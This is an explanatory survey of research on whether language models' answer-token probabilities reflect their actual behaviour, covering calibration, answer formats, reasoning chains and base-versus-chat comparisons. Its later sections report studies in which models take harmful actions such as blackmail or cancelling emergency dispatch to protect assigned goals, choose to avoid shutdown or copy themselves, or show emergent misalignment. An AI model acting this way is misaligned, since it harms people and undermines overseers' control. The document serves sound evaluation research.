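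Asking the chat models to state their confidence as a percentage gave worse calibration, with an average ECE of 0.61 against 0.22 for the letter probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found the reverse for GPT-4, whose stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because rating four options in turn, including three wrong ones presented as the model's own answers, is a different task from rating the answer the model chose.

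### Calibration over meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, but the answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7. A model is calibrated in this sense if, across all questions with a confidence of 0.7, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

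More than 650 calibration tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a full sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Many chat models were badly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

Base models are calibrated over meanings, which is surprising because pretraining only scores tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by considering how much a simple correction to the model's probabilities would reduce its loss. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a total probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there is only one other answer, lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no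 correction of this kind would reduce its loss. Good pretraining should already have made such easy corrections, provided that the model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it starts to write. This last step is a conjecture, but experiments support it. Models that could easily learn to predict the distribution of their own answers were also better calibrated.

The argument depends on the cross-entropy loss, so it covers pretraining and SFT but not training for reward. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly concludes from theoretical analysis that SFT gives well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, produce overconfidence. But SFT models can still be miscalibrated, because the theory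 guarantees calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis that named instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes of miscalibration.

Written reasoning made even base models miscalibrated, but in the other direction, by making them underconfident. On school-level word problems, a base model's most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, yet it often appeared in far fewer than 100% of the samples.

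### The answer key

In Nakkiran and colleagues' method, the model's confidence in an answer is the share of its sampled replies that give that answer. If 35 of 50 replies mean Paris, the model said Paris in 70% of those runs, whether or not Paris is the right answer. Calibration is how well the frequency of an answer matches its chance of being right.

Suppose a chat model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99 on each of 1,000 questions and is right on 700 of them. Its ECE is 0.29, which is very poor, but 0.99 is still the correct figure for how often it writes that letter.

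Suppose the examiners then discover that their answer key was wrong on 200 of the questions, and that the model had been right on all of them. The ECE drops from 0.29 to 0.09, but the model's logits and what it will write haven't changed, so ECE can't be a measure of the model's behaviour.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that every standard calibration score requires judging whether each answer is correct. But many behaviours that interest safety researchers have no correct answer, such as recommending one of two acceptable treatments or agreeing to play a villain in a story. The probability of such a behaviour cannot be calibrated against correctness, although the frequency with which the model produces it is still well defined.

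When a model loses calibration, its token probabilities therefore stop being reliable measures of confidence, but they still show how often the model will produce each token. This is also true when the model is underconfident. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer in 60% of its written solutions. The chance that its most common answer is right is higher than 60%, but a user who asks once will see that answer 60% of the time.

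### Does 0.99 still mean more than 0.8?

The loss of calibration may prevent researchers from reading a probability as a measure of how firmly a model tends towards an action, beyond how often it chooses it. In a calibrated model, a probability of 0.99 reflects better evidence for an answer than 0.8 does, and a higher probability for an action might similarly reflect a firmer tendency to take it. But if training inflates confidence in answers whether or not the model has evidence for them, it may also inflate the probabilities of choices between actions. A model could then assign 0.99 to an action that it has only a weak underlying tendency to take.

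In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that would do this. They argue that preference collapse, the neglect of what a minority of raters preferred, carries over to new pairs of replies and even to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The preference-tuned models in their experiments had ECEs of 14% to 20%, which further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field reduced to between 2% and 7%. If an effect of training on comparisons between replies can spread to exam questions, there is no obvious reason it could not also affect whether a model follows an instruction.

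Kadavath and colleagues mention that, in earlier work on gender bias, RLHF models had a bias score very similar to that of a base model at a lower temperature. So the sharpening also affected a measure that is closer to behaviour than questions with a right answer are. The result also suggests that a score can change without the model gaining a new leaning, because a lower temperature exaggerates the leanings a base model already has.

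How much this matters depends on the form of the inflation. Suppose a base model chooses one action with a probability of 0.57 and, in another situation, a second action with a probability of 0.71. If post-training multiplies the log-odds by five, these become 0.80 and 0.99, and the higher number still marks the stronger original leaning. If post-training instead adds 4 nats to the log-odds of whichever action is ahead, they become 0.986 and 0.993. The order is unchanged, but the difference is so small that few people would notice it. If the size of the boost varies from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons, even the order becomes unreliable.

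For answers, there is good evidence against the last possibility. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. It measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 50% means the probabilities contain no information about which answers are right. The ten answers at the start of this section would score 62%.

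GPT-4 Turbo scored 86% and Llama 3 70B scored 82%, while the weak Falcon 7B scored 52%, barely better than chance. Among the ten most accurate models, the probabilities beat chance convincingly in 99 of 100 tests. More accurate models had higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83), but they were not noticeably better calibrated. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. In a good chat model, an answer given a probability of 0.99 is more likely to be right than one given 0.8, even if neither number is the actual chance of being right.

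This is only part of what the researcher wanted. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether post-training multiplied the log-odds or added a constant to them. Plaut and colleagues didn't test base versions of their models, so their results don't show how much information post-training removed. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and reinforcement learning has become a larger part of training since then.

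The bigger gap is between answers and actions, because a choice between actions has no answer key. The studies of answers used one to check whether answers with a probability of 0.99 were correct more often than those at 0.8. One possible substitute is the amount of pressure needed to change the choice. A researcher could collect decisions that a chat model makes with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.99, argue against each with equal force, and see whether the model sticks to the 0.99 decisions for longer. Running the base model on the same decisions would help show whether it already favoured the 0.99 choices more strongly or whether fine-tuning only raised their probabilities by more.

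## Does the probability of an answer token match what the model writes and does?

Researchers often study a model's decisions with multiple-choice questions. They describe a situation in the prompt, label the possible responses A and B, and ask for a letter. They then read the probability of each letter at the first position of the reply and divide each by their sum, so they add up to 1. This takes one pass through the network instead of hundreds of sampled replies that someone would have to read and classify.

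*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers ranked answer options by probability for early models like GPT-3 because those models followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Chat models can answer in their own words, and they often begin with something other than an option's letter.

### When the letters have little probability

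Suppose a chat model usually starts its replies with "Sure", sometimes with the "I" of a refusal, and rarely with an answer letter. Suppose also that it chooses B in 80% of the runs that start with "Sure".

| First token | Probability | Ends in A | Ends in B | Ends in a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| "B" | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.720 | 0 |
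| "I" | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Total | 1 | 0.195 | 0.725 | 0.080 |

The two answer letters together have only 2% of the probability, and A has three-quarters of that, so normalising over the two letters gives A a probability of 0.75. The model actually chooses A in about 20% of runs. The normalised figure doesn't show how little probability the letters had, because 0.015 and 0.005 give the same result as 0.75 and 0.25.

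The total probability of the letters, *m*, limits how wrong the shortcut can be. Let *q* be the normalised probability of A. If the model sticks with any letter it opens with, the share of runs in which it chooses A is between *mq* and *mq* + (1 − *m*). In the example, these limits are 0.015 and 0.995, so the normalised probability of 0.75 is almost no guide to how often the model chooses A. In Liu and colleagues' diabetes study, the permitted words always had at least 0.98 of the probability, so a normalised probability of 0.9 means a rate between 0.88 and 0.90.

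Few researchers report *m*, the total probability a model gives to valid answers. Ansari reported it for requests for a random integer and excluded chat models with *m* below 0.10, one of which had an *m* of 0.002. A common remedy for low *m* is to write the opening of the answer for the model, so that a valid answer should come next. This can fail, as it did with Mistral-7B-Instruct, where *m* was below 0.0001 even with such an opening.

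This check is harder with closed models. According to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables, OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and the answer letters were consistently among them. But a letter in the top 20 can still have little probability. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.98, for example, a letter ranked second has at most 0.02. Other models in the study, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0, provided no log-probabilities.

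### First tokens against written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable answer letter differs from the option it writes. They put 414 survey questions about public issues to six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, with each question's options in ten different orders. For each prompt, they recorded the most probable letter, then let the model write a reply by greedy decoding. A trained classifier, which was 99% accurate on test replies, identified the option in each reply.

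For the smallest Llama 2 model, the two methods disagreed on as many as 66.2% of the questions. Larger models showed less disagreement, as little as 13.3% for the largest Llama 2. Refusals explain much of the disagreement, since the smallest model refused up to half of the questions, but the methods still disagreed considerably when refusals were excluded.

Stricter instructions improved the match between first-token and written answers for most models, but showing an example of the answer format often made it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options. The example changed the letter probabilities much more than it changed the written answers.

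The same problem affected questions with right answers. On MMLU, the smallest Llama 2 scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% by the first-token method, because the two methods disagreed on about half of the questions. The model refused every question in one subject, moral scenarios, but the first-token method still produced a score there for answers the model never gave.

These rates compare top choices, not probabilities. A model that gave A a probability of 0.51 and B 0.49 could produce a mismatch after a tiny change in context, and a model could match on every question even if its probabilities were very inaccurate. Still, a mismatch of 66% is far too large for near-ties to explain.

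*Look at the Text* followed up with four models and found mismatches of 10.2% to 56.8% on MMLU, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. Gemma 7B had the highest rate and usually opened by repeating "Answer:". Its first-token accuracy was 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its written answers were right 50.8% of the time. Reading a later token, where the letter usually appeared, helped only slightly.

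When the researchers shuffled the options, Gemma's written choices also varied less than its first-token choices, with an entropy of 0.56 bits versus 0.87. For the Mistral model, which nearly always began its answers with a letter, the two entropies were the same. Some of the models' apparent sensitivity to the order of the options came from reading tokens that they were unlikely to write.

### Newer models and other formats

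The mismatch rates come from old models, and the larger models among them had lower rates. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) found that probabilities gave steadier results than written answers for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers told the model to answer MMLU questions as a man, a woman, a migrant and so on. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.013 when they chose the most likely letter and 0.020 when the model wrote its answer.

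This result and the earlier ones can both be true. If a model reliably writes a letter, scoring the letters avoids some of the noise in generation. But a score can be steady without being accurate, for example if it is the same for every prompt.

The study's main results show another limit of multiple-choice tests, which can miss bias that appears in other tasks. In the multiple-choice MMLU experiment, only 5 of 720 comparisons between personas were statistically significant. When the researchers asked for a starting figure in a salary negotiation, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, and the models often suggested substantially lower figures to women than to men. Both experiments used written answers, so the difference came from the task. Even if the MMLU token probabilities had matched the written letters perfectly, they would not have revealed this bias.

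Listing the options can also reveal the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks when they see only the options.

In chat models that work through a problem before answering, the first token may have little to do with the decision. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment with Gemma 4 31B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The chat version gave nearly all its probability to one first token. It solved nearly as many problems when the researchers forced it to start with one of the next 19 most likely tokens, which suggests that the high probability mostly reflects a habit of phrasing. The base version's first-token probabilities were more spread out, but its accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token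 to 55% with the twentieth most likely.

### When the model reasons first

If a model writes out its reasoning before it chooses an action *a*, the probability of the action is a sum over everything it might write first:

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) · P(a | r)

Here *r* is one complete piece of reasoning, P(r) is the probability that the model writes it, and P(a | r) is the probability that the model then takes action *a*. The "Sure" example is a short case of the same sum.

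Suppose a model has to decide whether to report a colleague's mistake. In 60% of runs its reasoning favours reporting, and the answer token "report" then has a probability of 0.99. In the other 40% its reasoning favours silence, and "report" has a probability of 0.01.

P(report) = 0.6 · 0.99 + 0.4 · 0.01 ≈ 0.60

A researcher who generates one chain of reasoning and then reads the probability of the answer token will see either 0.99 or 0.01. Each value is correct for its context, but neither is close to how often the model reports the mistake. The probability is extreme because the reasoning already contains the model's choice, and the answer token repeats it.

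Averaging the probability readings over many chains gives the right answer, but is hardly better than counting decisions. With 20 chains, the typical error is about 11 percentage points with either method, because almost all the variation is between chains. If every chain ended at 0.6 instead, a single reading would be exact. How much reading probabilities helps therefore depends on how much the model leaves undecided until the last token, and a model that reasons well will usually leave little.

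Chains do disagree in practice, or the majority votes in Karouzos and colleagues' study could not have improved accuracy.

A researcher can make the model skip its reasoning and answer at once, but this doesn't solve the problem, because it measures how the model answers without reasoning. When Karouzos and colleagues did this with the Olmo 3 Think models, the models became much less accurate, so many of their answers must have changed.

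### From a letter to a harmful action

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) compares a model's answer letters with its actions in situations where it can preserve its goal only by doing harm. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The 18 harms include delaying non-urgent help, blackmail, and cancelling an emergency dispatch. Pairing each goal with each harm gives 252 conflicts. All the results come from one chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

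In what the researchers call the logit view, the prompt contains both outcomes and an instruction to answer with a single letter, and it ends with "Final answer:". The difference between the two letters' logits, which they call the margin *d*, is the log-odds of the harmful option.

They averaged over five wordings of the question and both orders of the options. Averaging margins and averaging probabilities can give very different results. If one wording has a margin of 6 nats and another has a margin of −2, the average margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability, which is the share of harmful choices across the two wordings, is 0.56.

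In separate prompts, Jaipersaud and Creager asked which of two losses was worse and which of two harms was worse, then used the answers to rate each goal's importance and each harm's severity. A formula that subtracted the harm's severity from the goal's importance explained 56% of the variation in margins for held-out conflicts. So the letter probabilities are not arbitrary, although all these measurements used forced choices.

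To connect the letter with an action, the researchers then continued the conversation. After the model's letter, they asked for one tool call, a structured command that software would carry out, which either did the harm or declined it. They also inserted each letter themselves, so that they could observe what follows a choice the model would almost never make. If *w* is the probability of the harmful letter, then

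P(harmful action) = w · q₁ + (1 − w) · q₀

where q₁ is how often a harmful action follows the harmful letter and q₀ is how often one follows the refusal letter. This is the sum over reasoning again, with a single letter in place of the reasoning.

The estimates were 0.981 for q₁ and 0.034 for q₀, so the action nearly always agreed with the letter. Letting these two numbers differ between conflicts hardly improved the predictions. In this set-up, when the letter for the harmful option has a probability of 0.9, the model takes the harmful action in about 89% of runs. *w* has to be calculated at the sampling temperature, which was 0.7.

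That is the best evidence for the shortcut, but the test was easy. The chosen letter was already in the conversation when the model acted, and the model had only two tools to choose from. The result shows that the model acts consistently with an answer it has just given, but not what it would do if nobody had asked for a letter first.

### The same conflicts in other settings

Jaipersaud and Creager also tested this by writing short fictional scenarios for 94 of the conflicts. They first asked for a letter again. The added context moved the margins towards refusal, along the fitted line

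d_scenario = −7.53 + 1.10 · d_short

On this line, if a conflict has a margin of 7 nats in the short prompt, its probability drops from 0.999 there to about 0.54 in the scenario. With a margin of 3 nats, the probability drops from 0.95 to about 0.01. The order of the conflicts changed less than the probabilities did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The short prompt therefore shows roughly which conflicts are riskiest, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would choose harm in a scenario.

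They then kept the scenarios and changed only the form of the response. The model either described its next step in a sentence or made a tool call from a list of five tools. Another language model judged whether each response did the harm, refused it, or did neither, for example by finding a safe alternative. The rate of harmful actions then splits into two factors:

P(harm) = P(harm or refusal) · P(harm | harm or refusal)

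The first factor is the rate at which the model settles the conflict one way or the other, which is always 1 when the model must choose between two letters. The last row of the table comes from another test, in which the model had to discover the conflict itself by working through a simulated mailbox.

| Form of response | Harm or refusal | Harmful share of these | Harmful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
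| One letter | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One sentence | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| One tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
| Mailbox | 16% | about 18% | 2.8% |

The letter probability is about half the rate of harmful tool calls in the same scenarios. The split shows that the difference comes from how the model settled the conflict rather than how often it did so, since slightly fewer tool calls than sentences settled it at all. The split doesn't explain why the model did harm so much more often with a tool.

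In the mailbox, the probability of the answer letter is far higher than the rate of harmful action. The harmful rate was 45.3% when the relevant messages were open and the prompt named the harmful action as the only way to save the goal. It fell to 25.4% when the model had to work out the action, and to 2.8% when it also had to find the messages. In that last condition, 84% of the runs ended without either harm or refusal, so the low rate is not evidence that the model refuses to do harm. Among the remaining runs, about one in six or one in five was harmful. A more capable agent that reached either harm or refusal in every run could have a much higher harmful rate without being more willing to do harm.

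The mailbox figures are less certain than the others because they depend on the judge. One of the researchers checked 30 runs and disagreed with the judge's labels on five. That is a lot of disagreement when the rate being measured is 2.8%, but it is unlikely to change the finding that most runs were inconclusive.

### Can probabilities describe everyday habits?

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at ordinary behaviour instead, such as whether an agent asks the user questions or searches the web. They had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, and labelled every run on 23 aspects of behaviour. For each aspect, a model's profile is the share of its runs with each label. The researchers then tried to recover these profiles without running the tasks.

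For each aspect, 14 of the models answered a questionnaire item ten times, choosing the option that described their typical behaviour. The researchers also used a probability probe on four open-weight models. They showed the model a question without any options, such as whether and when the assistant asks the user for information. They then fed in the full description of each label as if it were the model's answer and recorded the average log-probability per token. They exponentiated and normalised these averages to get a distribution over the labels.

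They scored both methods on mode agreement and similarity. Mode agreement is the share of the 23 aspects on which the method's most common label is also the most common one in the model's runs. Similarity is 1 minus the total-variation distance between the method's label distribution and that of the runs, so it also depends on how often each label occurs.

| Four open-weight models | Mode agreement | Similarity |
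|---|---|---|
| Probability probe | 28.3% | 0.492 |
| Questionnaire | 45.7% | 0.434 |

The two scores can favour different methods because a confident answer can be right about the most common behaviour and wrong about its frequency. Suppose an agent asks questions before starting in 60% of runs, afterwards in 30%, and not at all in 10%. A questionnaire that gives "before" every time identifies the most common behaviour, but its similarity score is only 0.6. A probe that gives 40%, 45% and 15% gets the most common behaviour wrong, yet scores 0.8. In the study, the questionnaire gave its most common label in 87% of answers on average. The corresponding figures were 65% for the probe and 60% for the models' actual behaviour.

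The probe's higher similarity is therefore weak evidence that it detects real habits. Picking labels at random would give a mode agreement of 33.3% and a similarity of 0.581, both higher than the probe's. That baseline is an average over all 14 models in the questionnaire, so the comparison is only approximate, but a useful measure should do clearly better than chance.

The probe averages log-probability over tokens, which may be part of the problem. Suppose two descriptions of 20 tokens have average log-probabilities of −2 and −2.5 per token. The probe gives them 62% and 38%, but the log-probabilities of the complete descriptions differ by 10 nats, so the model would write the first about 22,000 times as often as the second. Using totals instead of averages would favour short descriptions. The two versions of the probe chose the same label on only 30.4% of the aspects. Neither version measures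 how often the agent behaves as described, because the model can assign a high probability to a sentence about asking questions and still not ask any.

In 91% of questionnaire responses, the models reported asking the user questions both before and after giving a first answer, but they did this in about 16% of runs. Across the 14 models, a model's self-reports matched its own most common behaviour on 50.9% of aspects and other models' most common behaviour on 48.7%, so the self-reports contained little that was specific to the model.

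### Scoring responses that the model didn't write

Some researchers compare the likelihoods of two fixed responses, one harmful and one safe. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) did this with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that they had fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their score is the average log-probability per token of the harmful response minus that of the safe one. They warn that it "does not directly estimate generated misalignment", so they also sampled replies and had a judge rate them.

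Their two measures gave very different results. On nine test prompts, the average scores were −0.009 for the medical model, 0.013 for the financial model and −0.022 for the sports model. The judge rated 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7% of the models' sampled replies, respectively, as misaligned.

Results from a control model suggest that a score of zero does not mean even odds, and that those percentages fit that reading quite well only by coincidence. After fine-tuning on harmless medical advice, the control model had an average score of −0.151, which would convert to 46% misaligned replies if zero meant even odds. In a small pilot with different prompts, none of its 112 replies were misaligned. The score compares only two of the enormous number of texts the model could write, and how often it writes something harmful depends on all of them.

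The score may still detect changes. It was higher in all three fine-tuned models than in the original for nearly every pair of responses used to find the parts of the network involved. When Haseeb and Tahir switched off five of these parts on ten other prompts, the score fell most in the financial model and least in the medical one. Replacing the same parts with the original model's reduced the rate of misaligned replies in the same order, by 38 points in the financial model, 31 in the sports model and 16 in the medical one. With only three models, the matching order could be due to chance.

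### When is the shortcut sound?

Using an answer token's probability to measure behaviour works best when the token is itself the action. If a clinic's software reads one word from a model and flags the patient when the word is HIGH, the probability of HIGH is how often the software would flag that patient. For the two to match, the researcher has to use the clinic's exact prompt and sampling settings, and the model must not reason before answering. The permitted words should also together have almost all the probability.

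When the action comes after the letter, the researcher also needs to know how often each action follows each letter. The researcher can measure this with little compute by inserting each letter and sampling what follows. Jaipersaud and Creager's values of 0.981 and 0.034 make the letter a good substitute for the tool call in their two-step test. If the harmful action instead followed the harmful letter in only 60% of runs and the refusal letter in 30%, the model would take the harmful action in about 60% of runs even if the harmful letter had a probability of 0.99.

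A rough ranking may be enough for a researcher who only wants to know which situations deserve a closer look, and the rank correlation of 0.69 between short prompts and scenarios suggests that answer-letter probabilities can provide one. For agents and models that reason before they act, measuring how often a behaviour occurs requires complete runs. A hundred runs in one situation give a typical error of at most five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap like the one between 37.5% and 73.8%.

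## What can a base model's probabilities say about its chat version?

Base models are usually better calibrated than chat models and spread their probability more widely, so a researcher might use one to estimate what its chat version is inclined to do beneath the sharpening from post-training. Suppose a chat model gives a probability of 0.999 to turning down a bribe, and its base version gives 0.70. The researcher might read the 0.70 as the chat model's underlying inclination. This reading assumes that post-training hid the original leaning behind a near-certain answer without changing it.

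The calibration results don't support that step because they cover only questions with a right answer. The 0.70 is a prediction about how a text continues, which depends on who seems to be writing it.

### A mixture of authors

A novel, a company's help page and a forum joke would continue the same question differently. One can therefore describe a base model's probability for a continuation *y* of a prompt *x* as an average over possible authors or characters *a*:

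P(y | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) · P(y | x, a)

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) calls this the simulator picture and adds that the characters don't all get equal weight. Suppose a prompt asks an AI system whether it would copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down, and the base model's prediction mixes three characters.

| Character | Says yes | Weight in base model | Weight in chat model |
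|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 2% | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Science-fiction AI | 80% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Forum joker | 50% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average over characters | | 30% | 4% |

None of these characters says yes 30% of the time, so the base model's figure isn't the tendency of any one of them. A prompt that looked more like a help page would lower that figure without changing the weights. The chat model's 4% comes from the same three characters in different proportions.

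Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain emergent misalignment. Training a model to put security holes in code makes it more likely to simulate characters who would do that, and such characters also behave badly elsewhere.

Post-training may do more than change the weight of each character in the base model's mixture. If that were all it did, the chat model's behaviour would already exist somewhere in the mixture, although the average would not reveal it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers, in which case none of the base model's characters need behave as the assistant does. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that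 post-trained models can recognise when they are reading their own output, while base models can't. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

### Leanings that survive post-training

Some of what a base model predicts carries over to its chat version. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked 82 nouns by their log-probability. Words about individual achievement ranked higher in Llama 3.2 3B than in Gemma 2 2B, and words about relationships ranked higher in Gemma. The difference appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This difference in rank between two model families doesn't show how often either model would answer "Love".

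In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing behaviour. They define a base model's alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws from when prompted to act as a particular persona. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served goals such as avoiding shutdown.

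The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action in 45% of cases. Removing most discussion of AI from that text lowered this to 31%, adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. So a base model's probabilities for what "an AI assistant" would do depend heavily on what people have written about AI.

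All four models went through the same SFT and DPO. With an added prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one that had read about well-behaved AIs. The base models' rates were therefore informative about these two chat models. But the base model with the highest rate, 51%, ended up below the one that started at 45%, so ranking the chat models by their base versions would have picked the wrong one as the worst. Tice and colleagues suggest that a behaviour may be easier to train away if the model has seen a lot of it early on.

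### The log-ratio

A researcher with both models can also look at how much each reply's probability changed. The log-ratio of a reply *y* is ln π_chat(y) − ln π_base(y). If training reached the tilted distribution and the base model was the reference model, then

ln π_chat(y) − ln π_base(y) = r(y)/β − ln Z

Multiplying the difference between two replies' log-ratios by β therefore gives the difference between their rewards. The log-ratio shows which replies training favoured, but not how often the model gives them, because that also depends on each reply's probability before training. The table below shows a hypothetical case with three replies, and its last column uses a correction explained later.

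| Reply | Base probability | Chat probability | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | +6.9 | +0.0000035 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Z | 0.39 | 0.04 | −2.3 | −0.49 |

Measured by log-ratio, training favoured X far more than Y. At β = 0.1, X's reward would be about 0.64 higher than Y's. Yet the chat model writes X once in a million runs and Y in 95% of them. It also writes Z 40,000 times as often as X, even though training made Z less likely.

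Christian and colleagues had this problem with real models, where raw log-ratios were large for "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce. They multiply each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the last column. In a test on a version of Gemma they had fine-tuned to favour ten words about authority, the weighted score was better at picking out those words than the alternatives they tried. It still measures change, not frequency, so a reply with a probability of 0.9 in both models scores zero.

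Interpreting the comparison as a reward also needs care. In most chat models the reference model is an SFT model, so a comparison with the base model mixes the effects of SFT with those of the reward. Christian and colleagues also point out that, under mild conditions, any two models define a reward in this way. They calculated one that would turn Gemma into Llama, although neither model was trained from the other. It ranks "Freedom" at the top and "Love" almost at the bottom.

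### Where reinforcement learning changes the probabilities

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RLVR, one using DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other using SimpleRL, a more restrained recipe. The RL models wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems. At every position, the researchers compared the base and RL models' next-token distributions, given the same preceding text. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap.

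The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where it exceeded 0.1, the RL model's top token was usually already plausible under the base model. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. More than 80% of DAPO's top tokens were among the base model's top three.

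The base model solved about 8% of the problems. Meng and colleagues then let it write solutions but used the SimpleRL model's token wherever the two models diverged strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per solution this way raised accuracy above 25%, the level of the RL model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into the RL model's solutions lowered accuracy back to about 8%.

The base model gave a fair probability to nearly every token that the RL model preferred, but this doesn't show that it already had the RL model's tendencies. Small differences multiply over a long reply, so a reply made of likely tokens can still be very rare. If the base model gives each of 38 crucial tokens a probability of 0.5, it produces all 38 in about four of every trillion runs. The base model must also reach correct answers by other routes, because it solved 8% of the problems.

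### The first two tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that much of the difference lies at the very start of a reply. They split the probability of a reply into an opening *c* and a continuation *y*:

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

Training can change either factor. To study the second alone, they wrote the opening for the model and let it continue, a method they call prefilling. For the base model Olmo-3-7B, they used two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 42% to 78%, slightly above the RL version's 75%. For Qwen3-14B, opening with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

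In solutions written by the RL models, the KL divergence between the base and RL distributions peaked within the first two positions and stayed small afterwards. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65, and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. If base Olmo is right 78% of the time after the cue and 42% overall, a rough calculation puts its accuracy after other openings at about 36%. Raising the cue's probability to 0.65 would then increase overall accuracy to about 63%, even if the model continued each opening as before. The rest of the gain could come from other good openings, since the base model reached the RL model's accuracy when it continued openings that the RL model had written.

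The cues work because of the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's last stage of pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced it with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Prefilling "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy, compared with 2% with the original data. This fits the view of the model as a mixture of authors, in which the opening word makes one kind of document more likely than the others.

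None of the openings tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and the models studied went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Longer post-training may add abilities that no cue could bring out of a base model.

### From reasoning to conduct

Both studies used problems with checkable answers, whereas how a chat model treats its users comes largely from SFT and preference tuning. In Meng and colleagues' tests, SFT changed many more token positions than RLVR did on the same Qwen model. So we can't infer from their 5% figure that a chat model's ways of refusing, flattering or deceiving were already among its base model's likely choices.

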